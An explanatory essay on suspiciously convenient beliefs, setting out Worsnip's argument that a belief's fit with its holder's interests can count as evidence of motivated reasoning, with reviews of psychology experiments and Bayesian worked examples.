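# Suspiciously convenient beliefs: does a belief's convenience for its holder give a reason to doubt it?

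## What makes a belief suspiciously convenient

A suspiciously convenient belief is one that a person sincerely holds and can argue for, but that fits the person's own interests or desires so neatly that bias is a plausible explanation for it. A landlord who has read up on rent control and concluded that it hurts tenants may hold such a belief, as may a tenant who has read up on it and concluded that it helps them. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, ask whether a belief's convenience gives its holder a reason to be less sure of it. People say "well, he would think that" as though it were a reason to doubt him, but when someone says it about them, they insist that only their arguments matter.

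### Four cases

The philosopher Alex Worsnip (2023), in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, uses four invented people as examples. One is Connor, a billionaire who would gain enormously if the government abolished income tax. He is interested in economic policy and its moral foundations, and he has come to believe that taxing income is theft.

Amy sits on the US Supreme Court, has strongly conservative moral and political views, and is an originalist. Originalism is the view that a legal text keeps the meaning people gave it when it became law. For the US Constitution, *The Modes of Constitutional Analysis*, Brandon Murrill's briefing for Congress, explains that this is the meaning at least some part of the public saw in it at the Founding. Amy applies the idea to statutes and thinks judges should keep their politics out of interpretation.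 Yet her readings of the original meaning keep supporting the rulings a strong conservative would want.

Bernie is a socialist politician with deep ties to the labor movement. Unions tend to favor protectionist trade policies, such as tariffs on imports, because these protect their members' jobs. Many economists argue that the same policies keep people in developing countries in extreme poverty. Bernie would hate to think he was contributing to that, but he believes the economists are wrong and that freer trade would hurt both American workers and the foreign poor.

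Jennifer, the last of the four, is a philosopher who grew up in a strongly religious tradition and still has her faith. In ethics she defends moral views that broadly match those of her tradition, though she argues for them on secular grounds. In epistemology she argues that people may rationally stand firm when their equals disagree with them, and that learning where a belief came from is no reason to doubt it. Her epistemology thus protects her religion from two obvious challenges. It also contains an answer to whether the convenience of her beliefs is a reason to doubt them.

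These people have different politics, and each of their views has serious defenders. Each view looks suspicious because of how well it suits the person who holds it. A public school teacher, whose salary comes from taxes, could accept Connor's view of income tax on the strength of the same arguments, and nobody would call it convenient. With Amy the fit takes longer to see, because each of her readings might look ordinary on its own, and they stand out only when taken together.

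Worsnip adds three stipulations, one of which is that the people are sincere. Connor really believes that income tax is theft and is not just repeating a line that would make him richer. If he were only lobbying, he would not hold the belief, and the question of how confident he should be in it would not come up.

They also think they have good arguments that people without their interests ought to appreciate. If someone asked Connor why he believes what he does, he would lay out a case rather than say that the belief benefits him. Anyone who did say that would be admitting to having no reason to think the belief true, and we don't need a theory of convenience to criticize that.

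Finally, the arguments are fairly sophisticated, or at least not obviously fallacious or stupid. If they were stupid, a critic could reject them for that reason without mentioning Connor's finances. Worsnip leaves open whether the arguments are good enough to justify their conclusions. A reader who knew the answer would be in a better position than Connor, who knows only how the arguments strike him and that they suit him.

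### Two kinds of convenience

A belief can be convenient because its holder would like it to be true. A patient waiting for a test result wants the lump to be harmless, not just to believe that it is. Connor may be in this position, because if taxing income is unjust, he never has to choose between justice and his money. Jennifer may be too, because if it is rational to stand firm in the face of disagreement, she can keep her religious beliefs.

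One might object that Connor only needs income tax to be low, and it will stay low if enough other people think it unjust, whether or not they are right. Worsnip answers that a belief can also be convenient because it is comfortable to hold, whatever the truth is. Connor could campaign against income tax while privately thinking that justice demands more of it, but he would find it much nicer to think that his position is just. Amy could knowingly misreport the law to get the rulings she wants, but judges do not like to see themselves as doing that, so it is easier on her if she can convince herself that the law supports them. A more everyday example is the new recruit who gradually adopts his colleagues' political opinions. He gains from sharing them, and would gain just as much if they were false.

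Some of this comfort comes from not having to face a trade-off. Bernie already believes that protectionism helps American workers. If he also believed that it harms the world's poorest people, he would have to weigh one group against the other and accept that somebody loses. Believing that it helps both spares him that choice. Worsnip sees the same relief among people who oppose large-scale government intervention in markets and also deny that climate change is real. If there is no danger, they have nothing to weigh against the evils they see in regulation.

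The two kinds of convenience can occur together, and they correspond roughly to two mental processes. Wishful thinking is believing something partly because one wants it to be true. In motivated reasoning, a wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how one gathers or weighs the evidence, usually without one's noticing. Worsnip thinks motivated reasoning is the more likely cause in most cases, though he thinks his argument works for either.

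Many welcome beliefs are not suspicious. If a woman hopes the bakery is open and then sees people buying bread there, her belief that it is open suits her, but her hope had no room to influence it. Whether taxation is theft depends on arguments and on how much weight to give competing principles, which leaves a lot of room for a wish to influence someone's answer.

This kind of suspicion is older than the phrase "suspiciously convenient belief". Paul Ricoeur, a French philosopher, grouped Karl Marx, Friedrich Nietzsche and Sigmund Freud as the "school of suspicion" because they taught people to distrust their own conscious understanding of what they want and think. Brian Leiter (2005), in *The Hermeneutics of Suspicion*, gives the example of people who see an inheritance tax as an immoral "death tax" because their seeing it that way serves the ruling classes. That belief suits somebody other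 than most of its holders, so it resembles Connor's case but isn't an instance of it. Neil Levy (2020), in *Suspiciously convenient belief*, uses the phrase more narrowly, for beliefs about the consequences of actions, which tend to favor whatever the believer already thinks morally right. Of the four cases, only Bernie's arguably fits this meaning.

### Evidence about the world and evidence about oneself

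Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and measure it from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who thinks it is as likely as not to be sunny tomorrow has a credence of 0.5 that it will be. People can lose some confidence in a claim and still believe it. For example, Connor's credence that income tax is theft could fall from 0.95 to 0.85 without him giving up the belief.

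David Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, uses the weather to show two different reasons for a credence to fall. In one version, a person who expects a fine day sees an updated forecast and becomes less sure of sun. The forecast is first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether the claim is true, and it doesn't suggest that the person reasoned badly before. In the other version, the person learns that their past weather predictions were systematically too optimistic. They may have to become less confident of sun here too, although the discovery isn't about the day's weather. It is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has judged the first-order evidence. Christensen admits that one might hesitate to call it evidence about the weather, and the same hesitation can arise when the evidence is a sign of bias.

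*Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, a survey of the field, describes a case closer to Connor's. A detective knows that the butler is a friend, and that the friendship disposes the detective to think the butler innocent. The friendship bears on how far the detective should trust a feeling that the butler could never have done it, but it is not evidence about who committed the crime.

The friendship is also an irrelevant influence, which Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) defines as something that has influenced a person's belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Elise's birth in San Francisco may have shaped her opinions about gay rights without bearing on whether they are correct, but it does bear on somebody else's belief about where she was born.

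In a much-discussed example that Vavova retells, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later realized that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and those that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, since having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound. Vavova deliberately defines irrelevant influences without settling whether they give grounds for doubt, and she argues that some do and others do not. When a belief is suspiciously convenient, the suspected influence is the holder's own interests or desires.

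The last term is "defeater", which means information that removes or weakens a belief's justification. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, someone believes a wall is red because it looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer much reason to think so. Philosophers disagree about whether signs of bias can undermine a belief's justification in any similar way, and if so, how.

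### The question and the argument

Suppose a person notices that one of his beliefs matches what he wants or what would benefit him, so bias probably influenced it. Should noticing this, by itself, usually make him less confident in the belief?

The question is whether the discovery should "by itself" lower Connor's confidence, before he finds any flaw in his arguments. Hardly anyone would object if the discovery prompted him to recheck his arguments and he lost confidence because he found a flaw in one.

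"Income tax is theft" is a claim about tax, while "my belief that income tax is theft is badly supported" is a claim about Connor's own thinking. It is fairly easy to grant that noticing the convenience should make him take the second claim more seriously. The dispute is over whether it should also make him less sure that income tax is theft.

Worsnip calls the answer yes Significance and the answer no Anti-Significance. Each has a specific form, about convenience, and a general form, about any evidence of one's own irrationality. According to Anti-Significance, confidence should depend only on what the first-order evidence in fact supports. If Connor's arguments are strong, he should carry on as before, and if they are weak, he should not have been so confident in the first place; his billions make no difference either way. Worsnip sides with Significance and argues for it in four steps:

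1. The fact that a belief is suspiciously convenient is at least some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it.
2. Evidence that motivated reasoning produced a belief is at least some evidence that the belief is irrational.
3. People who get evidence that a belief of theirs is irrational should reduce their confidence in it. (This is the general form of Significance.)
4. So people whose belief is suspiciously convenient should reduce their confidence in it. (This is the specific form.)

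A belief is irrational in this sense if the holder's evidence does not support it, or supports it less strongly than the holder thinks. The argument requires Connor to be somewhat less sure that income tax is illegitimate, but it does not specify how much less. He can keep his belief, and he does not have to be certain that bias has affected him.

The second step is a stronger claim than it may seem, because one thing can be a sign of a second, and the second a sign of a third, without the first being a sign of the third. Learning that a card drawn from a shuffled pack is black raises the chance that it is the ace of spades, and the ace of spades is an ace, but black cards are no more likely than red ones to be aces. Likewise, convenience could be a sign of motivated reasoning, and motivated reasoning a sign of a badly supported belief, without convenience being a sign of a badly supported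 belief. Worsnip avoids this problem by making his second step about evidence of motivated reasoning, not only about motivated reasoning itself. But the step then holds for convenience only if the motivated reasoning that convenience indicates is the kind that distorts people's judgment of the evidence. Whether it is depends on how wishes influence reasoning, and how they could do so in someone as sincere as Connor.

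## How wishes shape beliefs without being noticed

People can't believe something just because it would benefit them. Connor, the billionaire who thinks income tax is theft, couldn't believe that 2 + 2 = 5 even if he stood to gain from it. The social psychologist Ziva Kunda built her theory around this limit in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), and most later research on motivated reasoning starts from her work. On her account, people who want a conclusion try to construct a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the unwelcome conclusion if they can't.

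### From a wish to a reason

Kunda distinguishes two goals people can have when they reason. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Directional goals affect which facts, principles and rules of inference people retrieve from memory. A student who wants to do well at university remembers her good grades more readily than her bad ones, and perhaps comes up with a theory that her kind of personality suits academic work. Her conclusion then seems to follow from the evidence, and it may really follow from what she has in mind. She doesn't notice that she knows other things that count against it, or that she would have thought of them if she had wanted the opposite conclusion. Kunda adopts the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this.

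Some experiments give fairly direct evidence that people's wishes slant their search through memory. Kunda and two colleagues led some students to see introversion as desirable and others extraversion, then asked them for memories of their own behavior. The students led to value introversion recalled more episodes of introverted behavior and tended to recall them first. In a related experiment, students who were mostly extraverts rated themselves as less extraverted after learning that introverts do better academically, but they still rated themselves as extraverts because what they already knew about themselves limited the wish's effect.

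Wishes can also influence which rules people use to reason. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was a green cab, and people estimate how likely it is that it was. They usually ignore how common green cabs are. When two psychologists asked people to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, those people took it into account. Kunda is cautious about this result, because playing a lawyer may just have made people think harder.

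People can also misread which way the evidence points. Dan Kahan, a law professor, and his colleagues showed people a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. A hasty reader sees that 223 is the largest number and decides that the cream works, but only about 75% of its users improved, compared with about 84% of the others. Other participants saw similar figures on whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. A reader who likes the hasty answer has less reason to check it than one who dislikes it.

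Wishes can also distort beliefs that a person has no wish about. The political scientist Andrew Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), imagines a reader who likes a politician and sees a newspaper report that she has abused her office. The reader doesn't care whether the newspaper is fair, but if it is biased, the report is weaker evidence against the politician, so he concludes that it is biased. In Little's model, a person settles on the conclusion that maximizes the logarithm of its probability given the evidence, plus a term for how attractive the conclusion is. When the remaining uncertainty follows a bell curve, the distortion equals the strength of the wish (how much more attractive a slightly more favorable conclusion would be) multiplied by the variance, which measures the uncertainty. The same wish therefore distorts beliefs more when the evidence leaves more uncertainty,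 as it does about whether income tax is just.

Wishful thinking does not require any of this case-building. In a 1951 experiment, children guessed whether they would draw a picture card from a pack. They knew how many pictures it held, yet more of them predicted a picture when pictures won a point than when pictures lost one. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) models motivated reasoning as closer to this than to case-building. In the model, people first estimate, unconsciously and without distortion, how probable each hypothesis is. They then adopt the hypothesis with the highest expected value, which combines these probabilities with how rewarding it would be to accept the hypothesis if it were true and if it were false. Suppose someone's evidence makes dramatic climate change 20% likely, and believing in it would be worth 10 to them if true and 2 if false. The expected value is 0.2 × 10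 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting the rival hypothesis has an expected value of 2, they end up believing in dramatic climate change.

If Kunda is right, Connor could go over his arguments again and find nothing wrong with any of them, because his error was in the considerations that never came to mind. On Rigoli's model, by contrast, Connor had unconsciously estimated that his evidence didn't support the belief.

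### Laboratory evidence

In a study Kunda published in 1987, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men who drank a lot of coffee showed no such doubt, so years of drinking coffee without harm don't explain the women's reaction. The women showed the pattern only when the article described the risk as serious.

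A follow-up by Sherman and Kunda examined how readers resisted such articles. People who had something to fear from a study's conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated those methods as less sound, even on technical matters such as sample size. They were still reading closely, since they rated the study's stronger parts above its weaker ones.

In the most famous experiment in this literature, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read two invented studies that used different methods, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. The researchers varied which method came with which result. The students saw each study's result first, then its details along with criticisms and replies. They rated how well each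 study was done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that did not. Opponents gave −2.1 to the study that found deterrence and −0.3 to the other. At the end, supporters said they had become more favorable to capital punishment by 1.5 points, and opponents said they had become less favorable by 1.7 (figures reprinted in Guess and Coppock 2020).

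An earlier stage of the experiment fits Kunda's limit well. When students had seen a study's result but not the criticisms of it, supporters and opponents both moved toward whatever the study had found. They resisted unwelcome evidence once they had criticisms to use against it.

In a 1995 study, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues paired students and randomly assigned them to opposite sides of a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) reviews this study and related ones. The students used documents from a real Texas case in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. They bargained for real money, and both sides lost some of it if they delayed. If they failed to settle, a judge's earlier decision determined the award. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the judge's award and could earn a bonus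 for accuracy. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the documents, and others only afterward.

Among pairs who knew their sides while they read, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their sides afterward, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle. Everyone read the same file and knew their side by the time they guessed, so the difference was whether they knew it while reading. The bonus rewarded accuracy, so a biased guess cost them money, and biased bargaining cost them more. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

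*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2019) pooled 51 experiments, with over 18,000 participants, that measured whether people judge the same information more favorably when it supports their politics than when it challenges them. Liberals and conservatives did so to nearly the same degree, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255. The overall correlation was 0.245, so the politics of the information accounted for about 6% of the variation in people's judgments. An effect that size is easy to detect in a large group, but it leaves most of what any one person thinks about a study unexplained. It also includes any differences in judgment that have nothing to do with wishes.

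### The same behavior without a wish

People who start with different beliefs can reason well and still judge the same evidence differently. Suppose Ann is 90% confident that the death penalty deters murder, Ben is only 10% confident, and neither cares which answer is right. They read a study that finds no deterrent effect. They agree that the study has a 50% chance of being sound, that a sound study is right 90% of the time, and that an unsound one is right half the time.

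If the study is sound, Ann thinks it has an 18% chance of finding no effect (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), and Ben thinks it has an 82% chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Both think an unsound study has a 50% chance of finding no effect. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, Ann's probability that the study is sound falls from 50% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or about 26%, while Ben's rises to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or about 62%. Ann now thinks the study is probably unsound and Ben thinks it is probably sound, just as Lord's students disagreed about their studies, but wishes played no part in Ann and Ben's disagreement.

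Their beliefs about the death penalty change as well. They both assume that a finding of no effect has a probability of 30% if the death penalty deters murder and 70% if it does not. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the finding is under each hypothesis, is therefore 3 to 7 for both of them. Although they disagree about the quality of the study, both become less confident in deterrence. Ann's credence falls from 90% to about 79%, and Ben's falls from 10% to about 5%.

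Guess and Coppock found this combination in real people. When they repeated the 1979 procedure online with 118 participants, supporters and opponents again each preferred the study they agreed with. But every student in the original experiment read one study on each side, so there was no control group to compare them with. Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence, and found that both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. They reject the claim that mixed evidence makes the two sides disagree more. An earlier study, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that people seldom become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even unbiased thinkers could become more extreme after reading it.

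Kahan describes the problem using Bayes's rule in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*. Prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio give posterior odds. Honest reasoners judge the likelihood ratio, or how strongly the evidence favors one hypothesis over another, by what bears on the truth, but in politically motivated reasoning, people's political outlook affects that judgment. Political outlook also correlates with prior beliefs, so an experimenter who sees only that conservatives and liberals rate a study differently can't tell whether political outlook or prior beliefs caused the difference.

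Hahn and Harris (2014) make this criticism of the whole literature in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*. They argue that a judgment has to be compared with what an ideal reasoner would have concluded before anyone calls it biased. They also cite experiments from the 1960s in which people saw colored chips drawn from a bag and estimated whether the bag held mostly red chips or mostly blue. People changed their estimates in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' rule required. The participants had no reason to prefer either answer, so slowness to change one's mind isn't by itself a sign of a wish. Critics similarly argued that the experiments in the meta-analysis had measured rational updating, and Ditto and colleagues answered them in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019).

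The critique shows that many experiments can't distinguish the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs. Wishes may still have affected the results, and they may also have shaped the prior beliefs. Ann may have become 90% confident through an honest survey of the evidence, or years ago because she wanted the claim to be true. Either way, she would respond to the new study in the same way and feel that she had responded fairly. This is uncomfortable for someone in Connor's position, who could assess every new argument about taxation impeccably and still have started from a view he formed because of his money.

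### Designs that separate wishes from prior beliefs

One solution is to assign people a wish at random, as Babcock and her colleagues did. Klein and Kunda told participants that a man who had just answered a set of history questions perfectly would be either their partner or their opponent in a trivia game. Those expecting him as a partner rated him as better at history. Those expecting him as an opponent thought luck played a larger part in the game and that the average student would do better at it. The groups were assigned at random, so they should have had the same prior beliefs on average. *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995) instead varied the pressure on people's self-esteem. In three studies, participants favored self-flattering theories of success only when they were under such pressure.

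The economist Michael Thaler tested whether wishes people already have affect their judgment. He asked participants for their median guess at a politically charged figure, meaning a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A news source that might or might not be truthful then told them which it was. Given their own beliefs, a truthful source was as likely to say "too high" as "too low", and so was an untruthful one. The message therefore gave them no information about whether to trust the source, and a Bayesian would trust both messages equally. Thaler's participants put more trust in the message that fitted their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. His 2024 paper is among the strongest evidence that political wishes distort judgment, because it compares people's answers with the correct answer that follows from their own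 beliefs.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, admire the design but point out that news rarely comes in this form. They used real ballot propositions and a different principle, that the order in which a rational person learns things should not affect their final beliefs. But if a wish influences how people read, it should have a larger effect when they have it before they start reading.

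In their first experiment, party loyalty was the possible source of a wish. Participants read reasons for or against a proposition, and learned either before or after reading them which party's politicians had endorsed it. An endorsement from their own party moved participants more than twice as much as a favorable reason did, and they found reasons more persuasive when the reasons agreed with their party. The order made no difference, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect. Many earlier researchers would have reported bias from the first two results alone, but a voter who thinks her party usually supports good policies can reasonably take its endorsement as evidence.

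In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side after reading the information, people arguing in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari also asked for opinions after each new piece of information, and found that people who knew they would argue in favor moved toward that side as they read. This shift accounts for roughly half of the effect of knowing one's side first, although the tests that showed it were not planned in advance. The planned test, of whether people better remember information that favors their side, found only a small difference that could have been due to chance.

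Some psychologists have suspected that wishes influence clever people's beliefs more, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. Kahan's skin-cream experiment supported this. Participants who were good with numbers interpreted the skin-cream data more accurately, but they disagreed most along political lines when the data were about gun control. However, in 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues ran a preregistered replication, with the analysis fixed beforehand, and did not find that numerate people were more politically biased. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large and representative American sample.

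Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, tested a related idea by comparing people's final beliefs with those an unbiased Bayesian would have reached. They measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. People who scored higher came closer to the Bayesian benchmark, and there was little sign that their politics distorted their beliefs more. Connor's wide reading on tax policy is therefore no reason to think he is especially biased, but it doesn't show that he is unbiased either. Kunda suspected that people who want both the truth and a particular answer may be more biased than those who care less, because they work harder to justify the answer they want. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote.

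### Whether people notice

Kunda and many others assume that people don't notice when their wishes influence their beliefs. They reason that people think only evidence justifies a belief, so anyone who noticed a wish's influence would correct for it, and any influence that remains must have gone unnoticed. If they are right, someone with a convenient belief can't tell by introspection whether a wish shaped it. Experiments have repeatedly found that people deny having biases they readily see in others.

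Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people sometimes notice such an influence. They asked 122 people in one study and 225 in another about propositions such as whether God exists, whether people have free will, and whether people ultimately get what they deserve. The better participants thought it was, morally, to believe a proposition, the more strongly they believed it, even after accounting for how much evidence they thought they had. Some said they lacked the evidence for beliefs they held. In three more studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo induced people to reason in morally motivated ways. The participants recognized the influence on their judgment and regarded their reasoning as ideal anyway. They did not show the usual tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves.

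Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, extends this beyond moral goals. Many participants approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals influence their factual beliefs. Only those who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias in his experiments. He also found that people treated a mere anecdote as evidence when it favored their side. In his last two experiments, even people who said they cared only about evidence did this when they had a moral motive. A purely Bayesian explanation has difficulty with this leniency toward weak but welcome evidence, and can more easily explain why people are hard on unwelcome evidence.

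These findings apply better to some of Worsnip's invented cases than to others. Bernie, the socialist who thinks that protectionism does not hurt the foreign poor, gets a moral reward from a factual belief, and on reflection he might admit that solidarity is part of why he holds it. Jennifer might make a similar admission about her belief in God. Connor gains money from his belief, which few people would accept as a good reason to believe anything, so he has more reason than Bernie to keep the influence hidden. There is also less evidence that he would notice it, because his belief is a moral one and Cusimano and Lombrozo deliberately limited their studies to beliefs about matters of fact.

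Worsnip stipulates that all four think their arguments are good. Feeling that they have reasoned honestly should reassure them only a little, because they would feel the same way if they had gone through the process Kunda describes.

### How much bias to expect

How much Connor should worry depends partly on how often motivated reasoning distorts beliefs like his, before we consider how well the belief suits him. No experiment measures this base rate, because experiments measure average differences between groups. An average shift of a few points could mean that everyone shifted a little or that a few people shifted a lot.

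Some survey answers that look like biased beliefs aren't beliefs at all. *Believing in Shmeliefs* (Levy 2024) cites a study that showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. The answer was obvious, yet 15% of self-reported Trump voters picked Trump's, which was smaller. Levy doubts they were sincere. He also thinks it is very difficult to separate motivated from Bayesian explanations with data, since one can often explain an apparently biased belief by supposing the person had unusual views about what the evidence would show.

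Recent reviewers disagree about how much motivation influences belief. Rigoli calls the evidence that it does compelling, but concedes that the debate is far from settled. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, say it is still an open question how to tell whether a measured bias comes from motivated reasoning. They suggest that the effect is probably strongest when a belief is central to someone's identity, but want more research on whether it also occurs when identity is not involved. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than people think and may arise mainly when people are arguing. They found little difference between parties, or between strong and weak partisans, and speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters.

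If they are right, an average rate for the public is the wrong one to apply to Connor, Amy, Bernie or Jennifer. All four argue for their views, and three do so for a living. In the experiments where people had to argue a side, knowing the side in advance nearly always increased the slant. The one exception Little and Nunnari mention ended in a choice about what to consume. Participants in these studies were assigned their positions by chance and held them for minutes, whereas Connor chose his and has held it for years. His wishes have had longer to affect his beliefs, but he has also had longer to hear from critics, and nobody has run an experiment that shows which matters more.

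The size of the effect is easier to judge than its frequency. Knowing one's side in advance added a few percentage points to a difference in voting intentions, and about $11,500 to a disagreement over a $100,000 claim. Shifts of that size would seldom turn an open question into a certainty, but they could easily move someone from doubt to belief. The experiments were not designed to show how often this happens. If someone guessed that motivated reasoning has noticeably affected a tenth of the contested opinions that their holders argue for, or half of them, either guess would be hard to refute. The experiments also don't show how much more likely bias is when a belief suits its holder. Estimating that requires comparing people whose interests differ.

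## When convenience is a sign of bias: wealth, taxes and denied trade-offs

The argument from convenience starts with the claim that when a belief suits its holder's interests, that is at least some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it. Experiments in which students argue one side of a lawsuit show that wishes can distort judgment, but not whether being a billionaire makes Connor's view of income tax more suspect than a schoolteacher's.

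Worsnip has two reasons for thinking that they do. Motivated reasoning is very common, so any political belief may have come from it. And a convenient belief is the kind we would expect motivated reasoning to produce. Someone who thinks that Connor's wishes played no part has to accept that unbiased thinking happened to lead him to the same belief that biased thinking would have. Worsnip grants that such coincidences happen. He only needs this one to be fairly unlikely, and how unlikely it is varies a good deal from one belief to another.

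### The odds for a single belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. When we learn what Connor thinks, we multiply the odds that he is biased by a likelihood ratio:

odds of bias after learning his view = odds of bias before × (chance of this view if biased ÷ chance of this view if unbiased)

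Suppose for simplicity that every billionaire wants income taxes to be either lower or higher. Suppose motivated reasoning has biased the tax opinions of 40% of them, 90% of the biased ones want lower taxes, and the unbiased ones split evenly. Before we know Connor's view, the odds that he is biased are 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. If he wants lower taxes, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1.2, which is a probability of 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.55. If he wants higher taxes, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, so the odds fall to about 0.13 and the probability to about 0.12.

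In a hypothetical group of 100 billionaires, 40 are biased, of whom 36 want lower taxes and 4 want higher. The other 60 are unbiased and split evenly, 30 each way. So 66 want lower taxes, of whom 36 (55%) are biased, and 34 want higher taxes, of whom 4 (12%) are biased. Sorting people by opinion doesn't change how many of them are biased, so if the share is above 40% in one group, it has to be below 40% in the other.

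This rules out a common kind of suspicion. A critic may attribute one billionaire's support for lower taxes to greed and another's support for higher taxes to a wish to look good. Either may be true of a particular person. But if as many billionaires crave admiration as crave money, the biased ones will split evenly between the two opinions, just as the unbiased ones do, and the likelihood ratio is 1 for both. A critic who would have suspected Connor whichever opinion he held therefore can't use his opinion as evidence that he is biased.

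A likelihood ratio of 1.8 is modest. The experiments on motivated reasoning would fit a starting figure much lower than 40%, and if only a tenth of billionaires were biased, Connor's opinion would raise the chance that he is biased to about 17%. His opinion would still be "some evidence" of bias, which is enough for the argument's first step. But Worsnip also calls convenience "pretty good evidence" of motivated reasoning. That seems too strong for one belief on a question with two main answers, because an unbiased person would have an even chance of holding the convenient one. A long run of convenient conclusions, like Amy's in her readings of the law, is much harder to put down to chance.

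Connor's view is more specific than a preference for lower taxes. He thinks that taxing income is theft, and perhaps only 2% of unbiased people would come to think so. That doesn't make the likelihood ratio enormous, because biased billionaires can choose other convenient views, such as that high taxes slow growth, that governments waste money, or that the rich already pay their share. An unusual opinion is a sign of bias only if it is more common among biased people than unbiased ones. If 4% of biased billionaires think taxing income is theft, the likelihood ratio is 2.

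### Innocent explanations

The 50% in the example is the chance that Connor would support lower taxes if his wishes had played no part in forming his view. The right figure is the one for somebody with a similar upbringing, temperament, career and knowledge, which may differ from the figure for the general public. Anything other than a wish that would lead such a person to the same view raises the figure for Connor and weakens the evidence of bias.

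Connor's belief may have come before his interest in holding it. He may have decided at nineteen, when he had no money, that people are entitled to everything they earn. If people who believe this are more likely to go into business, many billionaires will have believed it before they were rich. This weakens the suspicion that Connor is biased but doesn't remove it. A nineteen-year-old who expects to be rich, or whose parents are, already has an interest in believing it. And even if Connor's interest didn't create the belief, it may have preserved it, since he might have dropped the view by forty if it had stopped suiting him.

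Interest and belief may also have a common cause. Parents who run a business can pass on both a respect for private property and a talent for making money. Jennifer, the religious philosopher, may owe both her attachment to her church and her moral outlook to her childhood. In that case, her wish to keep her faith need not have biased her moral reasoning, though her upbringing is itself an irrelevant influence that she may need to worry about instead.

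People's circumstances sometimes give them real knowledge. An employer knows from experience what it costs to dismiss someone, and a landlord knows which repairs he put off after the city froze his rents. Their opinions about labor law and rent control may suit them and still reflect facts that other people haven't had to notice. But the same circumstances keep people from seeing other things. Connor sees every tax bill he pays but little of what the money does, so he could know a lot about taxation and still have a lopsided picture of it.

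Finally, the view may follow from the holder's values. A union organizer who cares above all about workers' security will conclude that firing people should be difficult, a policy that also protects her own job. Someone who values liberty far more than equality will oppose most taxes whether he is rich or poor. Values can support a policy in this way, but they can't show that a factual claim is true. Bernie's socialism gives him a reason to care about the foreign poor, but no reason to think that tariffs help them.

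In the table, as in the example, 40% of billionaires are biased and 90% of the biased ones want lower taxes. The only figure that changes is the probability that an unbiased person like Connor would want lower taxes.

| Chance that an unbiased person like Connor wants lower taxes | Likelihood ratio | Chance of bias if he wants lower taxes | Chance of bias if he wants higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
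| 30% | 3.0 | 67% | 9% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 55% | 12% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 46% | 18% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 40% | 40% |

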